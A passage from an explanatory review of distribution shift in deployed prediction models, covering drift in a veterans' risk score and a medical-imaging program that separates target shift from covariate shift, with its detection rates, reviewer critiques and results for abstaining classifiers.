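*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), which studies a risk score for US veterans, instead measures the change in the outcome rate and the change in each input separately. The researchers also retrained the model without the inputs that changed most or had the strongest effects, and measured the drift again to see how much those inputs had contributed. This can show which inputs matter, but it doesn't cleanly separate target shift from covariate shift, because target shift changes the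 inputs too. Comparing the inputs separately among patients with and without the outcome would avoid this problem.

Davis and colleagues also recommend updating models in response to periods of rapid drift, not only at fixed yearly or half-yearly intervals.

### Identifying the type of shift automatically

Labels often arrive late, so developers would like to identify the cause of a shift without waiting for them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows why this is difficult, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. In one scenario, the customers change and more of them leave. In the other, only the way the company records their data changes. Both scenarios alter the model's inputs, but only the first changes the share of customers who leave.

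The program by Roschewitz and colleagues (conference version published in September 2025) is designed to distinguish such cases in medical images. It uses two detectors because each misses shifts that the other detects. The first compares the disease classifier's outputs on new and reference images. It was better at detecting changed class proportions, but it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. The second compares general image features from a network trained without labels, and it detected those changes about 85% of the time with 250 new images.

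After detecting a shift, the program resamples the reference images to match its estimate of the new class proportions, then checks which differences remain. With 500 new images (or 250 mammogram examinations), it correctly identified 89% of covariate shifts caused by a different mix of scanners or source datasets. When the class proportions changed as well, it recognised both changes in 85% of trials with 1,000 images. When nothing had changed, the detectors raised a false alarm about 5% of the time on most datasets, so a hospital that ran the check weekly could expect two or three a year.

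The weak point is the estimate of the new proportions, because it assumes target shift before the program has established that it occurred. Suppose a new scanner raises a classifier's false positive rate from 10% to 12% while 1% of patients are still ill. If the program estimated that 3.5% were ill, reference images resampled to that proportion would produce about as many alarms as the new images. The program could then report a mixed shift even though the proportions have not changed.

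In one chest X-ray dataset, changing the mix of two scanners often altered the classifier's outputs, but the program still identified more than 80% of these shifts with 500 images. Both scanners were already in the reference data, however. A new scanner or a milder form of the disease would be a harder test.

A conference reviewer raised a related objection, that without labels it is hard to tell changed proportions from a model that works badly on new data. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that this is why their program also looks at image features. They also agreed to fix the mistake in their definition of target shift. Another reviewer pointed out that they had not tested any corrections for shift. Their results therefore show how often the program identifies the right type of shift, but not how much this would improve a hospital's classifier.

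No program of this kind can detect a change that leaves the inputs the same. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares such a change with target shift for classifiers that may decline to answer. In one test, which used requests to a virtual assistant, the precision of the accepted answers fell to 75% when the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%. Reweighting with the true proportions restored precision to 94%, but the system then answered only 46% of requests.

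A change in the relation between inputs and classes was harder to repair. With a 5% shift of this kind, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 91%, but only by roughly halving the share of requests the system answered. With a 10% shift, the recalibrated system declined every request. Monitoring also often missed smaller shifts, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.
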